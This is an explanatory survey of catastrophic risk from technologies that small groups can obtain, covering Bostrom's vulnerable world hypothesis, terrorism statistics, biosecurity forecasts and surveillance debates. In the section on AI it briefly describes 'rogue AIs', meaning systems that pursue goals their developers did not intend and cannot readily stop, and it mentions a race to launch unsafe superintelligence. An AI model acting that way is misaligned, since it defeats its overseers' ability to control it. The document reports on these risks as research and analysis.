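# Catastrophic Risk from Dangerous Technologies That Small Groups Can Obtain

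## What makes a technology both dangerous and accessible

Some technologies let one person or a small group harm a great many others. Vehicles and explosives have done so, and drones, malicious software, toxic chemicals, disease agents and nuclear material could. Many of these technologies have become cheaper and easier to obtain. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from small actors ask whether this trend could go so far that an individual or small group without a state's resources could cause a disaster as large as those that, so far, only wars, famines and epidemics have caused. They disagree about which technology deserves the most attention now, and about how to weigh dangers with a long record against dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that have not yet produced a catastrophe.

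### How many deaths make a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the academic literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* and found that definitions vary. A common definition of a global catastrophe is the death of "a significant fraction of all humans" or a comparable loss of well-being worldwide. It reserves "existential" for human extinction or something about as bad, such as a permanent collapse. RAND (2024), in an assessment that follows from a 2022 act of Congress, uses a definition with no number, covering incidents that would significantly harm or set back civilization at a global scale.

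People who measure catastrophic risk have to choose a minimum death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute set it at more than 100,000 when it asked biologists and skilled generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Other studies start at one million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths, and some forecasting surveys require the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today.

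Lawmakers set the threshold for catastrophe much lower. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is "catastrophic" if an AI model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law on the same subject originally used 100 people, but its legislature lowered the figure to match California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An attack on one crowded train could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An estimate of the probability of "catastrophe" therefore means very little unless it includes the threshold used.

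Past events give some sense of scale. The death tolls below come from the 9/11 Memorial's *The Memorial*, the City of Hiroshima, the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* and, for the two older epidemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

| Event | Deaths | Highest bar it clears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | More than 50 killed or injured |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima | About 140,000 by the end of 1945 | 100,000 |
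| Covid-19, 2020–2023 | 7.0 million reported; 22.1 million excess deaths | One million |
| Influenza of 1918 | More than 50 million | One million |
| Plague of Justinian, sixth century | About 25 million | A tenth of humanity |

(Excess deaths are deaths above the number that past trends would predict. They include people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care.)

Justinian's plague, in the last row, killed over a tenth of the people then alive but well under 100 million, so the two highest thresholds rank past disasters in different orders. The deadliest terrorist attack in the table would have to have killed more than thirty times as many people to reach the forecasters' threshold of 100,000 deaths.

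### What a person needs besides instructions

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) recalls wanting a telescope as a teenager. He could read about telescope-making for free in library books, but he had no money to buy a telescope or make one.

Accessibility has at least seven parts: knowledge, skill, materials, equipment, money, helpers, and the chance of being caught. A project usually needs all of these to be favorable at once, so even a dramatic improvement in one may change little. Ten more library books would not have given Joy a telescope, but one good book might have if he had already had the glass and the tools.

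Money is often a smaller obstacle than one would guess. The 11 September attacks took 19 hijackers and an estimated $500,000, according to figures reprinted by The American Legion (2018), and many small businesses could raise that much. The plotters also needed trained people who were ready to die, and they needed to keep the plan secret. These two needs conflict, because each extra person who helps with the work might also talk, back out or make a mistake that the police notice.

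Skill is the requirement that outsiders most easily overlook. In *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011), the weapons proliferation specialist Jonathan Tucker separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down as a recipe, from tacit knowledge, which they gain only through practice. He was writing about laboratory biology, but the distinction also applies to cooking or carpentry. Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who can teach it to an apprentice and loses it without practice. Some belongs to a team of specialists who have learned to fit their work together, none of whom could do the whole job alone. Team knowledge is harder to transfer because a newcomer has to rebuild the working arrangement as well as learn the steps. Tucker describes fieldwork by Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University, who found that even expert biologists relied on intuition from years at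 the bench and did not work from written protocols alone. Since 2006, one scientific journal has published videos of experiments to show details that text fails to convey.

But techniques tend to need less tacit knowledge as engineers automate them and companies sell them in kits, a trend called de-skilling. This has happened many times, and advanced high school students can now use some laboratory methods that once required specialists. People have also predicted de-skilling that didn't happen. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined do-it-yourself genetic engineering kits that gardeners would use to breed new roses and orchids. The historian Helen Anne Curry found much the same promise in the decades after 1925, when agricultural interests said that amateur gardeners would soon create new plants with radium, x-rays and chemicals. The methods did produce new roses and orchids, but they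 never reached amateurs. Tucker concluded from such cases that de-skilling is real but uneven, and that in the biology of his day it had affected only a few steps of a long process. Experiments are needed to find out how many of the other steps have since become easier.

A technology that is easy to get may still make a poor weapon. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, therefore judges each biological technique by how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need to carry out an attack, and how far defenders could prevent or limit the harm. Concern rises when several of these factors favor the attacker. The committee called its ratings a snapshot. Companies and universities keep removing technical bottlenecks for commercial and scientific reasons, so a rating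 can go out of date even if no would-be attacker has done anything.

### Lone actors, groups, organisations and states

How accessible a technology is depends on who is trying to obtain it. A lone actor has to provide everything needed, but has no accomplices who could betray the plan. A small group can divide the work. A large organisation, such as an armed movement or a wealthy sect, has premises, an income and members to draw on. A state has more of all of these, plus laboratories that can operate legally and budgets that last for decades.

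Tucker thought states had the greatest advantage over everyone else where team knowledge matters. The Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes needed specialists from several fields to work together for long periods, and states are generally better at assembling and maintaining such teams.

The categories overlap, however. The US Department of Justice concluded that the government scientist Bruce Ivins acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and that he used the resources of the institution where he worked. That makes him a lone actor, but one with equipment and training close to a state's. An estimate of what "individuals" can do depends heavily on whether it includes people like him.

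### Risk, threat and intent

Risk is most simply defined as likelihood multiplied by consequence. In two of their categories for biological attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume about one small incident a year, with at most tens of deaths, and a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills thousands to tens of thousands. If a small incident kills 10 people and a disaster kills 10,000, the disasters account for most of the combined risk despite being much rarer, because they contribute 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year, while the small incidents contribute 1 × 10 = 10.

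The hard part of calculating the risk is estimating the likelihood. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, which gives roughly a 20% chance per year. They then halved that figure by judgement because many of those cases fell in great-power wars. They had no historical record for anything on the scale of a global catastrophe.

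Some researchers also find the two-part formula too crude. Jehn and colleagues describe work that splits risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as disaster scientists do. For an epidemic, the hazard is the disease, exposure is the number of people it reaches, vulnerability is how badly it affects them, and response is what doctors and governments manage to do. The split matters because the same hazard can have very different results. European diseases, often several at once, reached Native American peoples who had no immunity to them, and the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population.

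Security analysts use a second formula for deliberate harm, in which a threat requires both intent and capability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list groups that had the intent, among them Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that sought biological weapons to bring about human extinction. They judged that, as of 2017, no non-state group had possessed the capability for a biological catastrophe. States did have the capability, and at least one ran an offensive biological programme in most years of the twentieth century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any had directly tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Accessible technology is worrying because it could give people with the intent the capability as well. Accidents fall outside this formula because a careless researcher can cause one without intending harm.

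### Harm that stays put and harm that spreads

A bomb does its damage once, around the place where it goes off. Even at Hiroshima, the risk of death depended on distance. About half of the people within 1.2 kilometres of the point below the explosion died that day, according to the City of Hiroshima, and those who survived the day were more likely to die later the closer they had been to that point. An attacker needs roughly twice as many bombs to do twice the damage.

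A contagious disease can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission alone. If each infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. The size of the disaster therefore depends on how people mix, how immune they are and how quickly anyone responds, and hardly at all on how much effort the attacker put in. During Japan's biological warfare in China, attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, while one attack that set off a regional outbreak led to an estimated 30,000 deaths, according to records cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Not all biological weapons are contagious. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and the 2001 anthrax letters harmed few people beyond those who came into contact with the spores.

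Self-copying software multiplies in the same way, but by spreading between machines instead of people. Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networks, thought in 2000 that such programs could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Taking down a network is more serious now that hospitals and ports depend on them.

Spreading harm widely is also difficult. To threaten humanity as a whole, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and spread faster than people could detect and treat it. In nature, there is often a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept these points but argue that biotechnology might combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart. Attackers' own interests are another constraint. Nobody can control whom an epidemic infects, so it is a poor weapon for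 a movement that wants its own side to survive. It remains attractive to the few people who want everyone dead.

### Where AI comes in

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can answer questions, write computer code and, with the right software around it, carry out tasks on a computer. These systems matter here first as a source of knowledge and advice. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with such a tool than without it. Of the seven parts of accessibility, a model clearly supplies knowledge but not materials. It is much less clear whether it can substitute for skill.

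Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Loss-of-control risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and that they cannot readily stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls these "malicious use" and "rogue AIs", and adds two other sources of danger, competition between developers and accidents inside organisations. The categories overlap when someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent, which the paper counts as malicious use even though the aftermath would look a lot like loss of control.

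### Joy and Rees

The modern worry that small groups could obtain catastrophic technologies goes back to two writers at the start of this century. One was Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who published an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. Joy argued that the technologies of the twenty-first century, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would require neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would amplify it enormously.

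Joy's standing made the essay hard to dismiss. A reply in *The Invisible Future* conceded that he was "clearly no Luddite", in a passage that also recalled Einstein's and Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons. The weak point in his claim is the word "alone", because knowledge doesn't supply the skill, equipment and other things that a boy with a pile of library books would still need to get a telescope.

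Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a related case in his book *Our Final Century?* (2003). In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an essay announcing the book, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act or mistake would be enough to set it off. He wrote that such a world might be too unstable ever to come about, like a very high house of cards. Long before then, however, millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day without an organised network, and he feared that society would corrode once people realised that nobody could prevent the next one. Rees has since repeated the point in an interview with The Sunday Times, contrasting atom bombs, which nobody can set off in a kitchen, with newer technologies that could give small groups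 a global reach. By 2013 he was summing up the danger as "error or terror", which covers accidents as well as attacks.

In the book's most famous line, as quoted by the South China Morning Post, Rees puts the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" will survive the century at "no better than 50-50". He gave no calculation for the figure. Some later writers have made the claim stronger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report it as about a 50% chance of human extinction, but a civilisation can collapse and leave most of its people alive. Rees also bet on a narrower forecast, with the psychologist Steven Pinker taking the other side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the underlying fear into an explicit hypothesis about what some inventions would do to a world organised like the present one.

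## The theoretical case that wider access raises catastrophic risk

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful or wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

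Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the idea secret, but he could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would have spread it. If the government had closed physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason. Someone might also have published the idea on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to print secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and the article's writer argued that secrecy helped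 keep such weapons in production. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, nuclear explosions destroy several cities, and governments then confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present situation, in which police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Most people want ordinary things such as money and comfort, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation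 even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy destruction and bad incentives

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the one that concerns small actors. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it to devastate civilisation. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. Suppose a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive, though a rich terrorist organisation would be much more dangerous than before. If the same team could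 instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of people would together devastate civilisation by each destroying a city, without needing to coordinate. Their motives might include hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom adds that after the first such attack, everyone would know that it could be done.

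Bostrom's other types of vulnerability don't require unusually malicious people, and keeping technology away from small groups would do little to prevent them. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction, as two nuclear states would if whichever struck first could survive unharmed. Bostrom also includes a race to build superintelligent AI in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose the lead to someone more reckless. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and it adds up to a catastrophe, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, people set off a hidden danger by accident. American scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Had scientists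 been similarly wrong in concluding that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, human history would have ended in 1945.

### The arithmetic of many capable people

The case for Type-1 danger rests on large numbers. Suppose a million people are able to attempt a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not try is 0.999999. The chance that nobody tries is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one attempt. (The average is one attempt a year, but some years would have two or more and others none.)

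The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| People able to try | Yearly chance that each tries | Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of a success in one year | Chance in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | All | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | All | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in 40 million | All | 2.5% | 22% |
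| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people worldwide. But his estimate covers everyone who would act at some point, and the calculation needs a yearly rate. If each of them acts once, at a random time over 40 years, the yearly rate is one in 40 million and the chance of an attempt falls from 63% to 2.5%.

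The sum also assumes that people able to act are as likely as anyone else to want to. If the work takes ten years of training, people who want everyone dead may be rarer among those who finish it, though the American anthrax case suggests they are not entirely absent. As a technology gets easier to use, the people capable of using it become more like the population as a whole, and the assumption becomes more accurate.

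Independence is doubtful too, because attackers copy each other and share causes. Suppose that nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and ten people try in the tenth. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if attempts were independent. Such clustering lowers the risk if a single success would be enough for devastation, because more years pass without an attempt, but raises it with easy nuclear weapons, where devastation takes hundreds of attacks close together.

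Deterrence reduces attempts by people who have something to lose, but it does not reach the people in Bostrom's residual, so only failure or interception can stop them. If the police stop half of all attempts, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to 39%. To lower it to 1%, they have to stop 99 in every 100 attempts, or 9,999 in every 10,000 if a hundred times as many people become capable of causing a catastrophe.

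Bostrom thinks halving the number of willing people would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly as likely that the real figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Each of these figures is about ten times the one before, while halving the number of willing people only halves the total damage, so in most cases it would not change whether civilisation survives.

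### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, an even larger disaster than Bostrom's. They accept that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will want this. But they think it would be much harder for one person to bring about than for a group, and that in most cases everyone in the group would have to share the motive.

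This greatly weakens the simple arithmetic. If each of a million capable people has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing in a given year, the chance that at least five are willing in the same year is about 0.4%, and those five would still have to find one another. But groups do not form by chance. An ideology brings like-minded people together and can make more of them, so the number of suitable ideologies matters more than the number of disturbed individuals.

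Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible motives for trying to wipe out humanity. Some religious and utopian groups believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, though many of their members are content to wait for outside forces to destroy it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. The third motive is strong negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering is what counts, which could lead someone to conclude that ending all human life would be kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view. A group's motive can also limit its methods. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, which ruled out any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

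They then distinguish three routes. One is an "existential attack", in which terrorists cause the disaster themselves or provoke others into causing it. Biological weapons are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could plausibly cause it on their own, because living agents multiply. Even a terrorist nuclear bomb in New York would not threaten humanity, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences. Terrorists might instead try to set off a war between nuclear states, but this would work only if relations were already very tense and leaders reacted just as the terrorists hoped.

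An "existential spoiler" is sabotage of a defence against another danger. For example, delaying a mission to deflect an asteroid would take far less ability than building a weapon, but it would harm nobody unless a large asteroid were on its way. The third route, "systemic harm", is unintended. If a group killed many people with an engineered microbe, governments might restrict biological research, which might leave scientists without the tools to deal with a worse natural pandemic.

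Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity, but that the chance is "extremely low" in the near and medium term. This is a judgement based on past failures and a rough comparison of motives, abilities and circumstances, and they leave a detailed assessment to future research. They also expect that advances such as AI could lower the barriers considerably. An attack that killed ten million people would fall well short of their threshold, so their conclusion gives little reassurance about catastrophes of that size.

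### Whether small actors have become more destructive

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He acknowledged that Bostrom had not claimed that the world is vulnerable. But he said many people in technology were claiming that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of these technologies.

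He quotes two people who doubt it. The writer Kevin Kelly said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Bostrom thanks in his paper, plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. It climbs extremely steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon come out about equal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. (A thief, as one reader of the post objected, doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build.)

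This is a good argument against claims of a steady trend, but a weaker one against Bostrom, because a black ball would be a sudden break and the record before it might look calm. However, this kind of defence could protect the hypothesis from almost any evidence.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and government stay as they are. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, easy instructions for making something catastrophic, are possible.

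Nielsen's strongest example is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that burned the sand, took oxygen from the air and destroyed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, the inhabitants could not have learned of the danger from their long and peaceful history.

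Nielsen rejects the argument that an easy catastrophe, if possible, would already have happened by accident. He argues that accidents produce only a minute share of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones directly. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

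Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all future technologies. The danger of each technology also depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a city with fire engines. People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, and an economist's will differ from a security expert's. His examples are good reasons to keep the question open, but they can't be used to estimate a probability.

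### Does faster science help attackers or defenders?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to quantify the dilemma. He assumes that biology will at some point allow small groups to release engineered viruses, which begins a "time of perils" when everyone faces an extra yearly risk of death, *d*. He then asks whether it would be better to pause science for a year to delay that period.

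He begins with a simple version. A parent cares about a child and a grandchild, each of whom will have a life worth *U*. A year of science brings the perils forward by a year, which costs 2*dU*. It also makes the grandchild richer and healthier, which adds fractions *x* and *y* to the value of that life. The two sides balance when

*d* = (*x* + *y*) / 2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which on his scale of well-being makes *x* about 0.125%. He credits science with 56% of the rise in life expectancy, or about 0.19 years of life for each year of research, which makes *y* about 0.26%. The break-even risk is therefore close to 0.2% a year, or roughly 0.12% to 0.15% in his fuller models. The forecasts he uses imply an extra risk between 0.002% and 0.04%, so the benefits of science easily outweigh the harm if the harm is counted only in deaths.

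The risk of extinction can change whether a pause is better, because extinction would also destroy the value of every later generation. If biosecurity experts' forecasts of extinction are right, a pause is better for anyone who values the future beyond the present era at more than about 100 to 500 years of today's world. If superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) are right, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

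Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. He also puts a 50% chance on new discoveries still affecting the danger, and a 50% chance on faster science not getting the world to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk. He admits that a large enough loss in those 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in all the others. He doesn't do that calculation, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience, and he recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That policy is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the original question for anyone who values the distant future highly.

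He also has an argument that faster science favours defenders. New technologies are expensive at first, so large organisations get them before small ones. The atomic bomb project took about a thousandth of the American workforce at its peak, and no non-state group has ever built a nuclear weapon. Most people don't want to harm others, so groups that do are usually small and find it hard to recruit specialists. Suppose the stock of possible tools grows by a rate *g* each year, a share *s* of them is defensive and a share *o* offensive, and small organisations get everything *T* years late. The number of defensive tools that large organisations have, for each offensive tool that small ones have, is then

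*s*(1 + *g*)^*T* / *o*.

With equal shares and a 20-year delay, this is 1.49 if tools grow by 2% a year and 1.81 if they grow by 3%. Faster growth makes the delay more valuable because large organisations discover more during it.

AI could remove the delay. If it gives small organisations a fraction *x* of the tools they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes

*s* / (*o*[(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*]).

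(Clancy's printed version has a 1 in place of the last *x*, but the line before it leads to the formula given here.) At 3% growth, the ratio falls from 1.81 to 1.29 if AI opens up half of the missing tools. If it opens up all of them, the ratio is 1 no matter how fast science advances.

Comparing the numbers of offensive and defensive tools may be misleading even with the delay intact. If offensive tools are ten times as common as defensive ones, faster science still improves the ratio, but only from 0.15 to 0.18 in the same example. A critic in the debate under Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may have to keep a protective technology running everywhere. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative cost, so a vaccine might have to cost $1 a dose against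 a virus that costs $5 per infection. Clancy's formula includes neither deployment nor cost. It also assumes that only small organisations attack, which leaves out states, as well as insiders who already have a large organisation's equipment.

### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting all technological development is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. That leaves policing good enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

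To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If these detect something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would need global governance because a pandemic could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens. Politicians also could not wait for a clear warning before building the system, since that would take years and the danger might arrive within days of a publication.

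Bostrom says that he has not weighed the whole case for and against these measures, though readers have often missed this. He recognises that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try something better. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can see the surveillance data.

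Plotters are also hard to identify because they are rare. Bostrom supposes that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotters, a test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter.

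Surveillance could even produce more plotters. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but radicalisation could cancel out the benefit of surveillance. If a police state stops 90% of attempts but makes ten times as many people willing to try, the number of successful attempts stays about the same.

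Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a further danger, that a major attack could frighten governments into adopting total surveillance, which authoritarians then take over. They use the Nazis' response to the Reichstag fire as their model of how rulers exploit an attack. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), AI-driven mass surveillance has spread under democratic as well as authoritarian governments.

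Tabarrok argues that a panopticon would not help even if preventing extinction were the only goal. Cheap vaccines or protective equipment might prevent it instead, and a state with total surveillance might not use it to stop pandemics. Bostrom's defenders reply that if vaccines could save everyone, the disease would not have been a black ball. That is true by definition, but it means that nobody can know whether a real technology requires mass surveillance until they know how good the defences against it could become.

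Nielsen dislikes the idea of living under Big Brother and suspects there are alternatives. He still wants researchers to try designing "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect plans to cause a catastrophe while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. Past systems mostly served the regimes that built them and had little outside oversight, so he thinks better ones are possible. He has not yet worked out a design.

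Ćirković would rather start with the inventions, by having researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on one another so that they can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. The map would need careful handling, since an attacker could also use it to find dangerous technologies. Bostrom suggests beginning with modest steps in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, such as requiring background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He warns that these steps would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

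## Attacks with vehicles, aircraft, explosives, drones and software

Bostrom's black ball would be a new invention, but terrorists have killed large numbers of people mostly with old technologies, such as trucks, airliners and explosives, which are common because people need them for other purposes. Drones and malicious software are more recent.

### The deadliest attacks so far

| Technology | Deadliest attack by a non-state actor | Year | Deaths |
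| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked aircraft | Attacks of 11 September, United States | 2001 | 2,977 |
| Vehicle bomb | Mogadishu, Somalia, probably by al-Shabaab | 2017 | At least 587 |
| Bomb aboard an aircraft | Air India Flight 182, off Ireland | 1985 | 329 |
| Drones | Kalogi, Sudan, probably by the Rapid Support Forces | 2025 | 114 |
| Vehicle ramming | Nice, France | 2016 | 86 |
| Malicious software | Ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company | 2024 | 1, among other causes |
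| Hazardous materials in bulk | No comparable attack (the accidental Beirut explosion gives the scale) | 2020 | More than 200 |

Some of these rankings are uncertain. The Mogadishu bombing was the deadliest with a single vehicle, but four vehicle bombs that struck Yazidi communities in northern Iraq on one day in August 2007 may together have killed more people. Estimates of their death toll range from several hundred to almost 800. A drone attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killed at least 112 people in 2023, two fewer than at Kalogi, but nobody has established who carried it out.

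All the attacks except the one on the blood-testing company exceeded California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. None came close to 100,000 deaths, which would take about 170 bombings as deadly as the one in Mogadishu.

Several of the attackers were also too large to count as small groups. Al-Qaeda had training camps in Afghanistan in 2001, al-Shabaab controls territory in Somalia, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) are a paramilitary army at war with Sudan's regular army. The Air India bombers, a network of Sikh militants based in Canada, were closer to a small group. So was Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck bomb and one main accomplice. On this record, a small group can kill a few hundred people with ordinary technology, and a larger organisation carried out the one attack that killed thousands.

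### Vehicles and airliners as weapons

Cheap transport can serve as a weapon, or it can carry attackers or something dangerous to a target. An attacker who uses a vehicle as the weapon doesn't have to make one. Most adults in rich countries can drive, so an ordinary person already has most of what a ramming attack requires across the seven parts of accessibility.

In November 2015, teams from Islamic State (ISIS) killed 130 people around Paris (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Eight months later, one man in a truck killed 86 people in Nice. On New Year's Day 2025, a lone driver killed 14 people in New Orleans. The Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment gives 15, which seems to include the attacker, whom police shot dead. US intelligence expects the next attack in the country to come most probably from a lone attacker like him. Byman, Margolis and colleagues (2026), in *Global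 Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, also see lone actors and loose networks as the main domestic threat.

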